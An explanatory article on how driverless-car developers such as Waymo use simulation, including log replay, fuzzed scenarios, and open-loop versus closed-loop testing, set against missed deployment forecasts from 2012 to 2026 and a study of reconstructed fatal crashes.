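# Simulation in driverless car development and the problem of rare road situations

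## What a driverless car must do, and why simulation looked promising

A driverless car operates on public roads with no person in it responsible for driving. The best-known service is Waymo, a taxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project and is still part of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (March 2026) reported that vehicles requiring little or nothing from a driver were still mostly limited to specific services in a few American cities.

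The companies that develop driverless cars also build driving simulators, which are computer programs that reproduce a stretch of road, the traffic on it and sometimes the car's sensor readings. The driving software can then run as though it were on the road. Waymo has driven billions of simulated miles. The usefulness of that practice depends on what real driving involves.

### Supervised and driverless operation

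SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that regulators commonly cite, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (a system that can drive wherever a person could). At levels 1 and 2, a person must always watch the road. At level 3, they can stop watching but must take over when the system alerts them. All three levels are supervised, since somebody has to be ready to drive. Driverless operation starts at level 4, where the system does all the driving and, if something breaks, brings the car to a safe stop by itself.

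The cars that consumers can buy go no higher than level 2, according to *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, a page that the US National Transportation Safety Board updated in April 2026. Waymo tested a level 3 system for freeways in 2012, but gave up on that level after finding that people trusted the system too much and stopped watching closely enough to take over safely.

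A level 4 system works only inside its operational design domain, meaning the roads, areas, speeds and weather in which its maker designed it to drive or a regulator lets it drive. The domain can be as small as in one of SAE's examples, a vehicle that stays on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Waymo's is much larger and grows by permit. According to a Waymo filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, an amendment of 21 November 2025 opened more of the state to its cars, including San Diego and Sacramento. A developer can exclude whatever the software cannot yet handle, so figures for how well a driverless car drives should be read with its domain in mind. Unexpected situations can still arise inside the domain. In another SAE example, a level 4 car meets unannounced road construction there and cannot find a way around it.

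### One left turn

A driverless car at a green light with no arrow may have to turn left across oncoming traffic, a manoeuvre American drivers call an unprotected left. In Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike*, Nathaniel Fairfield, who led Waymo's driving behaviour team, calls it one of the trickiest things in driving. A safety report by Waymo (2020) divides driving into four questions: where the car is, what is around it, what will happen next, and what the car should do.

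The answer to the first question comes largely from a map. Before any car drives in an area, Waymo's staff build a three-dimensional map of it, including kerbs, lane markings, crosswalks and traffic lights. The car matches its sensor readings against this map instead of relying on GPS. Because the software has the layout of a junction before the car arrives, it can use its computing time on whatever has changed, such as a temporary stop sign.

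The car must next sense its surroundings. Cameras record colour, which lets the system read the traffic light. Lidar sends out millions of laser pulses a second and times their return. A pulse that comes back after 0.4 microseconds has bounced off something 60 metres away. Radar uses radio waves, measures speed directly, and keeps working in rain and fog. Perception software merges these readings into a list of objects, each with a type, position, speed and heading. At this junction the list might hold two oncoming cars, a cyclist behind them, and a pedestrian about to step into the street the car needs to enter.

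Prediction software then works out several paths that each of them might take. This matters because whether a gap is safe depends on the oncoming car's speed, which its driver can change at any moment. Suppose the turn takes five seconds and the nearest oncoming car is 100 metres away. At 30 mph, that car covers about 67 metres during the turn and reaches the junction some two and a half seconds after it is over. At 45 mph, it covers the full 100 metres and arrives just as the turn ends.

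The planner uses the predicted paths to pick a trajectory: when to go, along what curve, and how fast. Planning can't be cleanly separated from prediction, because the oncoming driver's behaviour depends partly on what the driverless car does. In dense traffic, a human driver edges forward to ask for a gap and watches whether anyone yields. Fairfield says the software has to "politely request" in the same way, without committing to the turn, and that this is difficult because "understanding people is hard."

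The last stage, control, turns the chosen trajectory into steering, braking and acceleration, and corrects small errors as the car moves. The whole cycle repeats many times a second, since the pedestrian may turn back or the cyclist may pull out from behind the second car.

The policy is the program or model that turns what the car perceives into driving actions. Developers disagree about how to build it. Early systems had a separate module for each job, such as finding pedestrians, tracking cars or noticing a light turning green. Waymo reports in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that it has replaced many such modules with a few large models and added an independent layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Other developers go further and train a single network to turn camera images directly into steering commands.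 Waymo objects that it is hard to see how such a network reaches its decisions.

### What Go and chess offered that a road does not

While developers were working on left turns, programs that learned by playing simulated games were overtaking the best human players. AlphaGo, from Google's AI company DeepMind, was the first to do so at Go. Older methods had not worked well for Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, nobody had found good hand-written rules of thumb for the game, so a program had to learn it from data. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo trained on the games of human experts and then on games against itself. It later beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion.

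The human games turned out to be unnecessary. Silver and Hassabis (2017) reported in *AlphaGo Zero* that, after three days of training, a successor that started from random moves and played only against itself won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. In this method, called self-play, copies of a policy learn by acting with or against each other.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then extended the method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with a program named AlphaZero. Its neural network takes in a board position and puts out a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate of the final result, *v*. To choose a move in training, the program explores 800 continuations from the current position, favouring moves that look good to the network and that it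 has not yet tried often. The share of continuations that pass through each move gives an improved set of probabilities, **π**. The program plays both sides like this until the game ends, and the rules then supply the result *z*: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win. Training adjusts the network's parameters *θ* to make this quantity small:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

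The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second pulls the network's move probabilities towards the better ones that the search found, and the third keeps the parameters from growing large. The next games start from a slightly stronger network, and the cycle repeats. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess this way in nine hours, or roughly 1,360 a second. After four hours it overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program already far beyond human strength, and the fully trained version played Stockfish 100 times without losing.

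All of this depended on what Silver and colleagues call "perfect knowledge of the game rules". The program used the rules to work out the position after each move, to recognise the end of a game and to score it. It could return to any position exactly, any number of times. Scoring took almost no computation and was correct by definition. Because the program played against a copy of itself, its opponent improved as fast as it did.

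More recent writers have generalised from cases like this one. Andrej Karpathy, who once led AI work on driver assistance at Tesla, argues in *Verifiability* (2025) that AI improves fastest where it can practise. He says this requires an environment that can be reset, is efficient enough to allow many attempts, and can reward them automatically. Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how easy the answers are to check, and that progress in the physical world is slower because iteration there is slow.

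Neither list includes known rules, presumably because a model that practises code or mathematics on a computer is already doing the real task. The same is true of board games, since a program that applies the rules of Go is a real game of Go. A driving simulator, however, only approximates roads and people, and it can be wrong about them.

| Condition | Go and chess | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Known rules | A short program states them completely | Partly met: traffic law and vehicle physics are well understood, but no rulebook gives what other people will do |
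| Exact restarts | Any position, at no cost | Impossible on a road; easy in a simulator, as far as the simulator matches the road |
| Cheap, correct scoring | The rules give win, draw or loss | Partly met: a computer can detect a simulated collision, but good driving also includes judgement, courtesy and comfort |
| Opponents that can be copies of the learner | Yes, and this is what a player needs | Possible in a simulator, but real road users are people and may not drive like the copies |

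Scoring driving is quite different from scoring a board game. AlphaZero did not need a separate AI system to grade its play, but Waymo has built one, the Critic, to grade its driving both in simulation and on the road, on matters from traffic law to how comfortable the braking feels. The Critic is a learned model, so it can grade driving incorrectly.

Chess and driving also differ in kind, which the last row does not show. In chess, one side's gain is the other's loss, so a strategy that holds up against the strongest possible opponent also holds up against a weak one. At a junction, both drivers want to avoid a crash, and safety depends on reading each other correctly. Two copies of the same policy could settle on a signal for "you go first" that no human driver has ever used. Fairfield points out that taking human drivers off the road would not remove the problem, since people would still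 walk, jog and cycle there.

Such doubts appeared as early as 2018, when the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Quanta Magazine that "games are a very, very unusual thing" and was unsure that AlphaZero's ideas would carry over readily. A robotics essay from the same year, *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World*, judged it hopelessly difficult to predict every possible video frame hundreds of frames ahead. It suggested predicting only the kinds of thing that can happen, rather than their exact appearance. For driving, that might mean predicting coloured boxes moving over a map.

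### Why developers wanted simulation anyway

Simulation that only partly met the conditions was still very valuable, most obviously for its speed. Waymo's *Off road, but not offline*, published in April 2020 when the pandemic had halted the company's road testing, reported that Waymo was simulating about 20 million miles of driving a day. Its cars had driven about the same distance on public roads in their entire history.

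Simulation also let engineers run tests that would have been too dangerous on a street. Waymo first used it to study disengagements, the moments when a human test driver takes the controls from the software. On the road, nobody can find out whether the driver prevented a crash or interrupted a manoeuvre that would have gone well. In a simulator, the engineers could let the software continue and see what happened.

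Simulation also made tests repeatable. No two real left turns are alike, so if a new version of the software does better than the old one, the difference may be due to traffic. A simulator can put both versions through the same turn. Engineers can also check whether a change that helps in one place makes the car drive worse somewhere else, before the new version reaches a real car. Waymo wrote in 2020 that most of its learning and development took place in simulation.

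Simulation probably attracted developers most because it let them stage rare events on demand. A car's safety depends heavily on what engineers call the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common. A test fleet may wait months to encounter one of them. In a simulator, engineers can take a recording of an ordinary left turn and make the oncoming car speed, add a cyclist, or put a distracted driver behind. They can also move the lanes, lay railway tracks across the junction, and set how aggressive the other drivers are. Combining five speeds, five arrival times, four types of vehicle and three degrees of aggression gives 300 versions of a single turn. Waymo also builds scenes that none of its cars has encountered.

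People had to think of each of those 300 versions and model the oncoming driver in it. Waymo now argues that there is no substitute for miles driven without a human in the car, because simulation may leave out what is unusual about truly new situations. Waymo has more than 200 million such miles, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it also has more experience than almost anyone in comparing simulation with real driving.

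The claim under test is that AI surpasses people first in closed, simulable domains, where the rules are known, a program can restart the task at will, and a computer can score the results easily and correctly. Driverless cars have covered billions of miles in simulation but arrived late and only partially on real roads, which is evidence either for the claim or against it.

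## Forecasts and deployments from 2009 to 2026

How late driverless cars are depends on which forecast is used and what it promised. Google started its self-driving project in 2009, and by 2012 its leaders were predicting dates. That September, its co-founder Sergey Brin appeared with California's governor at the signing of a law to allow testing on the state's roads. Brin told the audience they could "count on one hand the number of years" before people would experience such cars, which meant by 2017 (Garnier, 2012, *Google’s self-driving cars get green light*). He also predicted that the cars would be commercially available within a decade, or by 2022, according to MPR News' *Calif. governor signs driverless cars bill* (2012). The two forecasts don't necessarily conflict, since people could try a driverless car before they could buy one, but quoting only the first makes Brin seem rasher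 than he was.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, forecast more often and promised more. In his May 2019 essay *AGI Has Been Delayed*, Brooks quotes a list of Musk's forecasts that the journalist Victor Luckerson compiled for The Ringer. In 2015 Musk said that Teslas would have "complete autonomy" by 2017. In 2016 he said that one would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017, but this had not happened when Luckerson wrote. In 2017 he said that owners would be able to sleep safely in their cars in about two years, and in April 2019 he predicted that a million cars needing no human supervision would be on the road within a year.

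The older carmakers were almost as optimistic. Ford announced in August 2016 that it would have a car with no steering wheel or pedals operating in a ride service in 2021. General Motors (GM), which had bought the San Francisco start-up Cruise, told investors in November 2017 that it would launch a driverless taxi service in dense cities in 2019.

Chris Urmson, who had led Google's driverless car project, once hoped that his son would not need a driving licence by 2020. By 2019, as head of the start-up Aurora, he was telling reporters that driverless cars would phase in over 30 to 50 years. A reader who commented on Brooks's essay pointed out that, in the same spring, Urmson had also said tens of thousands of them would be on the road within five years. The two forecasts are consistent if he meant that driverless cars would arrive quickly in a few places and then spread very slowly.

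Of the sceptics, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has built and sold robots for decades, did the most to make his forecasts checkable. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated forecasts, and he has scored it every year since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) also reproduces a chart of 20 forecasts by executives. The target dates for 18 of them had passed, and by his count none of those had come true. He counts strictly, and does not accept Cruise or Waymo as driverless because people advise the cars remotely when they get stuck. Under SAE's definitions, a person who only gives advice is not driving, so both services qualify as driverless.

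| Forecast | Due | Result | Delay by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012: people can experience driverless cars | 2017 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020 | 3 years |
| Brin, 2012: commercially available | 2022 | Waymo sold taxi rides from 2020; no one could buy a driverless car in April 2026 | None for taxis; about 4 years and counting for cars to own |
| Musk, 2015: Teslas with complete autonomy | 2017 | Tesla's own taxis still keep to set zones in a few cities | 9 years and counting |
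| Ford, 2016: cars without steering wheels in a ride service | 2021 | Ford stopped funding the work in 2022 | Abandoned |
| GM, 2017: taxi service in dense cities | 2019 | Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022 | About 2½ years |
| Urmson, 2019: tens of thousands of vehicles | 2024 | Waymo had 1,500 in May 2025 and about 4,500 in November 2026 | 2 years and probably counting |
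| Brooks, 2018: taxis in 10 major US cities | No earlier than 2025 | Waymo passed 10 cities in spring 2026 | Forecast held |
| Brooks, 2018: taxis that stop anywhere within part of a major city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco in 2024 | About 8 years early |

### How late each milestone was

Driverless rides first opened to the general public in October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, three years after Brin's date and eleven years after the project began. GM missed its own date by about two and a half years. Delays of this size are ordinary for a large engineering project and, on their own, would be very weak evidence about the limits of simulation.

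Service in many cities took longer. If "many" means ten, an arbitrary threshold that Brooks also used, Waymo reached it in the spring of 2026. It served six metropolitan areas in February (Waymo, 2026) and 11 cities in April, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that tracks Waymo's disclosures. Only Brooks, among the forecasters in the table, predicted a number of cities. But Ford's plans for 2021 and Musk's million cars in 2020 would both have required service on about this scale, so it arrived five or six years later than they forecast.

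Not all of that delay was technical. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026), Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides in a few months, but it moves much more slowly elsewhere, especially where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis.

No driverless car can drive everywhere that people do. Waymo's cars operate only in areas the company has prepared, and since November 2026 they have also stayed off freeways, after a Californian order. Storms stopped its San Francisco Bay Area service for two days that month. Musk forecast complete autonomy by the end of 2017. It is now nine years late and very unlikely to arrive before the end of 2027.

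The claim, often repeated, that driverless cars are "over a decade late" is wrong for public rides and for service in many cities, but nearly right, with some rounding up, for cars that can go anywhere. People who repeat it are probably confusing delay with elapsed time. Fourteen years have passed since Brin's speech, but only the time beyond the five or ten years he forecast counts as delay.

Brooks, a sceptic, also got some forecasts wrong. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like the one he had not expected before 2032, though he still objected to the people helping behind the scenes and to where the cars stopped. A year later he wrote that Tesla's planned taxi without a steering wheel was years from any realistic deployment, but by December 2026 it was operating in two cities. He also thought it likely that Waymo would double from five American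 cities to ten during 2026, and it had reached 15 by October. Brooks was right that driverless service would spread slowly, but he was too pessimistic about how well it would work where it started.

Waymo's recent forecasts have been mixed. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) said the company was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. In November 2026 it still reported "more than half a million", and FutureSearch considers the target highly improbable. Waymo also planned to open in more than 20 additional cities during 2026, including London and Tokyo, and had opened in about nine by the end of October. These misses are much smaller than those of 2015 to 2019, when companies forecast services that nobody had yet run.

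### Simulated miles and road miles

Meanwhile, Waymo did most of its driving in simulation. In 2016 it simulated 2.5 billion miles, while its real cars covered a little over 3 million on public roads, according to The Atlantic's 2017 article *Inside Waymo's Secret World for Training Self-Driving Cars*. Waymo therefore simulated roughly 800 miles for each real one. *Where the next 10 million miles will take us*, a Waymo post from October 2018, gave running totals of nearly 7 billion simulated miles and 10 million real ones. By July 2019 the simulated total had reached about 10 billion miles, against a little more than 10 million on the road.

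The figures for 2026 are vaguer. Waymo (2026), introducing a new simulator in February, mentioned "billions of miles in virtual worlds" and nearly 200 million real miles with no human driver. In August Waymo wrote that its automated Critic examines millions of road miles a week "and tens of billions in simulation". The simulation figure could be weekly or a total, but a total seems more likely, since Waymo would have reached about 60 billion by then if it had kept up its 2020 pace of 20 million simulated miles a day. Fraga (2026) reported in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* that the road total passed 300 million miles in late October. On these figures, the ratio of simulated to real miles has fallen to roughly 200 to one, because real driving has grown faster than simulated driving.

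The ratios of 800 to one and 200 to one don't measure relative amounts of evidence, partly because developers choose simulated miles for their difficulty. Waymo's engineers told The Atlantic that they simulate "interesting" miles and leave out the dull commuting. This makes a simulated mile more useful than a road mile for improving the software, since the policy learns almost nothing from an hour on an empty freeway, but it makes the total nearly useless for measuring safety. If a policy crashes in one of every 1,000 simulated cases where another car cuts in sharply, an engineer can convert that into crashes per million miles only by knowing how often real drivers cut in that sharply, which requires driving on real roads.

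Simulated miles also repeat each other. Waymo might simulate one tricky stretch of road hundreds of thousands of times in a day. The Atlantic's reporter watched a Waymo engineer turn one four-way stop into 800 scenarios by varying the traffic. If the model of that junction lacks something important, such as a hedge that hides the pavement, all 800 scenarios lack it. A statistician would count them as much closer to one observation than to 800.

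Many of the early simulated miles also tested only part of the car. In most of Waymo's simulations in 2017, the simulator reported a pedestrian's presence directly to the software instead of producing camera or lidar data for it to interpret. Such miles can show whether the planner yields once it has that information, but not whether the car would mistake a pedestrian for a signpost. The other cars' drivers were also simulated, and Waymo's engineers said human behaviour was the hardest thing to simulate.

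Waymo's early road miles were largely supervised, so a test driver could take over before a mistake turned into a crash. The 300 million miles of 2026 are a much harder test because there was no test driver to step in. A developer with 3 million supervised miles and 2.5 billion simulated ones could therefore know a lot about how its software handled the situations its engineers had thought of, but little about how often an unattended car would crash. The forecasts of 2015 to 2017 date from roughly that stage.

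### Who left, and why

Uber had one of the largest test programmes. In March 2018 one of its cars struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The test driver did not react in time. A year later, according to Luckerson, Uber was aiming for a car that needed its test driver to step in only once every 13 miles, but was well short of that. Uber handed its self-driving unit over to Urmson's company, Aurora, in December 2020.

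Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen funded, closed in October 2022. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and said that profitable driverless cars at scale were still a long way off, while driver assistance would make money sooner.

Cruise got much further and, by Brooks's account, was the first company to run a regular service in the middle of a major American city. In October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise car then struck her and dragged her along the road. Brooks writes that Cruise was not entirely forthcoming about its safety problems, including this one. GM suspended the service within weeks and ended it in December 2024, citing the time and money it would take to expand.

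Money mattered in all three cases, and Waymo has had more of it than anyone. Alphabet reports Waymo's results inside a division called Other Bets, which took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. The division includes other businesses, so the loss is not all Waymo's. Waymo also raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed $5 billion in October. A company with the same technology but less patient owners might well have closed, so the list of exits is a poor measure of what the software could do.

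### The scale of service at the end of 2026

Waymo says it provides more than half a million trips a week (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*), about the same figure it has given since March. FutureSearch estimates that the number is between 550,000 and 700,000, because the cars' weekly distance grew by about half between the second quarter and late November, to 6 million miles. Waymo has about 4,500 vehicles, so each averages at least 16 trips a day.

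Sources differ on how many places Waymo serves. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas on 1 September, after Tampa, San Diego and Denver opened. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counted 14 cities a day later, and Hong counted 15 at the end of October. New openings explain some of the difference, and some probably comes from whether two nearby cities count as one area. The service areas are also growing. Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five markets in about a week in October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

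Waymo's business remains concentrated in California, which probably provides more than half of its rides. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, used regulators' data to count 1,528,823 rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week. The cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, because they have to reach their next customer or return to a depot. Waymo accounts for about one in ten thousand of the more than three trillion miles Americans drive each year.

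Tesla is far behind Waymo. It announced on 2 December 2026 that its taxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles, less than Waymo now covers in two weeks. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla did not explain whether the total includes supervised driving. Its Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, runs in Austin and Dallas and is due in Miami on 10 December. In January 2026, Amazon's Zoox was giving free rides in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco to people who had applied for them.

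Waymo's nearest rival in size has been the Chinese search company Baidu, which reported about 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, when Waymo's figure was somewhere between 250,000 and 400,000. Pony.ai, also Chinese, had nearly 1,000 taxis in November 2025 and was running driverless services in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen.

Driverless trucks are at an earlier stage. Aurora began using them to haul paid freight between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. Within weeks, it put a person back in the driver's seat as an observer at the truck manufacturer's request.

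## Replaying recorded drives

Waymo's simulator began as a tool for playing back recorded drives, including those in which a test driver had taken over. According to *Inside Waymo's Secret World for Training Self-Driving Cars*, its engineers named it Carcraft, after the video game World of Warcraft. The playback method, called log replay, runs driving software against a recording of a real drive in which the other road users repeat what they did. Its main advantage is that developers don't have to invent the traffic, because all of its behavior comes from real people.

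### From a recording to a test

A car records a drive with its sensors. Software converts the recording into a list of objects, like the one a driverless car builds on the road, and places them on a detailed map. This can be more accurate than perception in a moving car because the software doesn't have to work in real time. Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues (2021) labelled drives from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore this way to build *nuPlan*, a public test for planning software.

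An engineer next picks a moment in the recording and hands the car over to the new software. The software receives the scene and returns a planned path. A simple model of the car's steering and motion moves the car a fraction of a second along that path, and the cycle repeats, usually for several seconds. Meanwhile the other road users follow their recorded paths. At the end a program scores the run, checking whether the car collided, nearly collided, left the road, made too little progress or braked harshly.

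Carcraft draws a dashed outline where the real car was, so engineers can see where the new software behaves differently from the old. In one recording, a Waymo car turning left at a four-way stop stopped in the road when a bicycle approached. After engineers changed how the software yields, the simulated car kept driving and left the outline behind. Dmitri Dolgov, then Waymo's head of engineering, said in 2017 that a round of changes and tests had once taken weeks and now took minutes.

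### One cut-in, thousands of variants

A recording captures only one version of an event, so developers create variations of it. Waymo staged some of the original events at a former air force base in California, where staff repeatedly cut in front of its cars at 45 mph from different angles. By 2017, these tests had supplied 20,000 scenarios.

Engineers can then create variants of a cut-in as they did with the left turn, by changing a few quantities and running every combination. Waymo calls this fuzzing. For example, ten speeds for the other car, ten gaps and ten durations for its lane change make 1,000 variants. Testing each of these at five distances from the car behind makes 5,000.

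Some simulated scenarios will be unfair tests. If a car cuts in 5 metres ahead while travelling 5 metres per second slower, the car behind has one second before impact, which is less than most people need to react and brake. Waymo therefore runs a model of a human driver through the same scenarios for comparison. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a set of more than 13,000 scenarios, about half of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist. A raw count of simulated collisions can mislead. One software release had more of them than its predecessor because it braked earlier, but only one more when Waymo compared it with the modelled driver.

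In 2021 Waymo introduced a newer simulator, SimulationCity, which draws other people's behaviour from statistics of real driving so that variants occur about as often as they do on the road. Waymo's *Simulation City* gives the example of a tailgater who follows the car to a junction. In most runs he brakes in time, but in a few he is distracted and does not. Waymo says in the announcement that the spread of simulated outcomes gets closer to the real one with more runs, but gives no measure of how close. SimulationCity also simulates whole journeys, such as a 20-minute taxi ride across San Francisco, whereas replay usually tests a short isolated event.

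### A crash that a real driver might have avoided

Suppose a car and the one following it are both travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), 25 metres apart, when a third car cuts in ahead. In the recording, the first car holds its speed for five seconds before slowing, and so does its follower. The new software is more cautious and brakes immediately, at a gentle 2 metres per second squared. The follower keeps to its recorded path, so after *t* seconds the gap in metres is

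$$25 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2\cdot t^2$$

The gap between the cars reaches zero at five seconds. By then the braking car has slowed to 10 metres per second, and the follower hits it at 20 metres per second. The replay shows a rear-end crash that the more careful software appears to have caused.

A real driver behind would probably have seen the brake lights. If she starts braking at 3 metres per second squared after 1.5 seconds, the gap never falls below 18 metres.

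| Seconds after the car brakes | Gap with the recorded follower | Gap with a follower who reacts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 m | 25 m |
| 1 | 24 m | 24 m |
| 2 | 21 m | 21.4 m |
| 3 | 16 m | 19.4 m |
| 4 | 9 m | 18.4 m |
| 5 | 0 m (crash) | 18.4 m |

The crash could still be realistic. A driver who looked at her phone for the first four seconds would have 9 metres left and would need to brake very hard, at more than 5.5 metres per second squared. Whether the new software is safer here depends on how attentive following drivers are, which the recording doesn't show.

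Waymo met this problem when it studied test drivers' interventions. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company first replays the other road users as recorded and checks whether anyone's path overlaps with the simulated car's. If so, it replaces that person's recorded path with a modelled reaction, which allows for response time and the limits of braking and swerving. Waymo counted 47 contacts in 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, of which 18 happened on the road and 29 came from these simulations. Schwall and colleagues accept that future models may give different outcomes.

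The effect can be large. In *SimNet*, Bergamini, Ye and colleagues (2021) tested one planner in log replay and among learned road users that could react. Replay produced 60 rear-end collisions, and the reactive simulation produced 2.

Replay also hid a fault in the planner, which had learned to set off from a junction when the cars around it moved. In a replay those cars always moved, because they had done so in the recording. Reactive cars waited too, so the planner's car stayed still, and errors in which it was too passive rose from 32 in replay to 124 in the reactive version. Some of the 60 collisions also happened because the planner failed to start at a green light, so ignoring rear-end crashes in replay would have discarded true warnings along with false ones.

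More recent results support this. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,636 scenarios in which the car departs from its recorded path and forces others to respond. Replayed traffic caused 0.98 at-fault collisions with the car per scenario, against about 0.14 for the best learned models of road users. The researchers chose scenarios that would be hard for replay, so 0.98 doesn't indicate its ordinary error rate. The 0.14 is probably more interesting, since it suggests that replacing the recording with a learned model still leaves many errors.

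### Open-loop and closed-loop scores

In open-loop testing, the driving software proposes a path at each moment of a recorded drive, and a program compares that path with what the human driver did. The recording plays on the same way whatever the software proposes, whereas in closed-loop testing the software's choices change what happens next.

The braking example falls between the two, because the car moves as the software directs but the traffic does not react to it. Caesar and colleagues call this arrangement "non-reactive closed-loop". Waymo counts replay as open-loop and wrote in August 2026 that it is "insufficient" because the surrounding traffic does not respond to the car.

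Open-loop tests are quick and repeatable, so they would be very useful if they predicted driving ability. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) tested whether they do, using 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. Every score runs from 0 to 100. The open-loop score measures how closely a planner forecasts the human driver's path over eight seconds, while the closed-loop scores reward progress and comfort and penalise crashes.

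| Planner | Open-loop | Closed-loop, replayed traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open, a small neural network | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver, a larger neural network | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| A car-following formula from about 2000 | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed, which tests 15 variations on that formula and picks the best | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| The recorded human drive | 100 | 94 | 80 |

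PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any single-method planner, even though its only inputs were the car's recent motion and the centre line of its route, with no information about other vehicles. Those inputs are enough to guess where a human will go, because people mostly stay in their lane at a steady speed. In closed-loop tests, its small errors accumulated until it drove off the road. The old formula had the opposite problem, because it sometimes chose a different lane from the human, which is safe but scores badly as a forecast.

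The test may overstate the gap. The same formula controlled the reacting traffic, and *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) warns that this may favour planners built on that formula. But PDM-Closed did just as well among replayed cars, so shared assumptions about traffic can't explain much of the gap. A more serious concern is that PDM-Closed chooses its path with a scoring rule very similar to the test's own. Oddly, the human drive in the last row lost 14 points when the traffic began to react, presumably because the simulated drivers no longer did what the human had been responding to.

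Open-loop measures have since become better at predicting closed-loop performance. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, pooled published results for planners tested both ways. Distance from the human path predicted closed-loop performance poorly, with a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven planners (−1 would be perfect, since a smaller distance is better). A newer score, based on collisions, road departures and progress over four seconds of replayed traffic, had a correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. It still ranked some planners incorrectly, including SafeDrive, which came third on this score but fifth in closed-loop driving, where its caution led to penalties for slowness.

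Eight planners is a very small sample, and the closed-loop results came from another simulator rather than from road tests. Wang and colleagues also cite a Waymo finding that open-loop error and closed-loop failures fall together as a single design grows, but not across different designs. A developer could therefore reasonably use open-loop scores to tune one policy, but not to choose between different designs. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also treats open-loop scores only as proxy evidence.

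Closeness to a human driver's path seems to be least informative about safety in rare situations. A small deviation towards a cyclist is worse than a large one into an empty lane. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, had people compare planned paths with an expert's in 151 difficult scenes. Of three planners, the one with the smallest average deviation from the expert's path introduced a new danger in 65% of scenes, compared with 51% for the one with the largest.

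### The fatal crashes of Chandler

Waymo has also replayed crashes that its cars did not record. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. The study excluded crashes with missing records, roads that had since changed, speed limits above 45 mph or unsuitable vehicles, which left 72. An outside engineering firm, which did not know the purpose of the work, reconstructed each crash from police reports, photographs and other surviving evidence.

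The researchers then put Waymo's software in place of one driver at a time. In 52 simulations it replaced the initiator, whose unexpected move began the crash, and in 39 it replaced the responder, who had to react.

If the original driver was speeding, a Waymo car keeping to the limit would reach the junction later and might miss the crash by luck. The researchers therefore adjusted the Waymo car's starting point so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. They also assumed that the other driver would do nothing to avoid the crash, even if the real one had tried. The same assumption produced a false alarm in the braking example, and it generally makes this test harder too. The researchers ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

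As initiator, Waymo's software avoided all 52 crashes. This is less impressive than it sounds because people had caused these crashes by running red lights, drifting out of lane or turning without enough room, which software that follows the rules will rarely do. As responder, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes (82%) and reduced the severity of four. In one of those four, the impact speed fell from 51 to 29 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury from 29% to 12%. In the remaining three, which were unchanged, another vehicle hit the car from behind.

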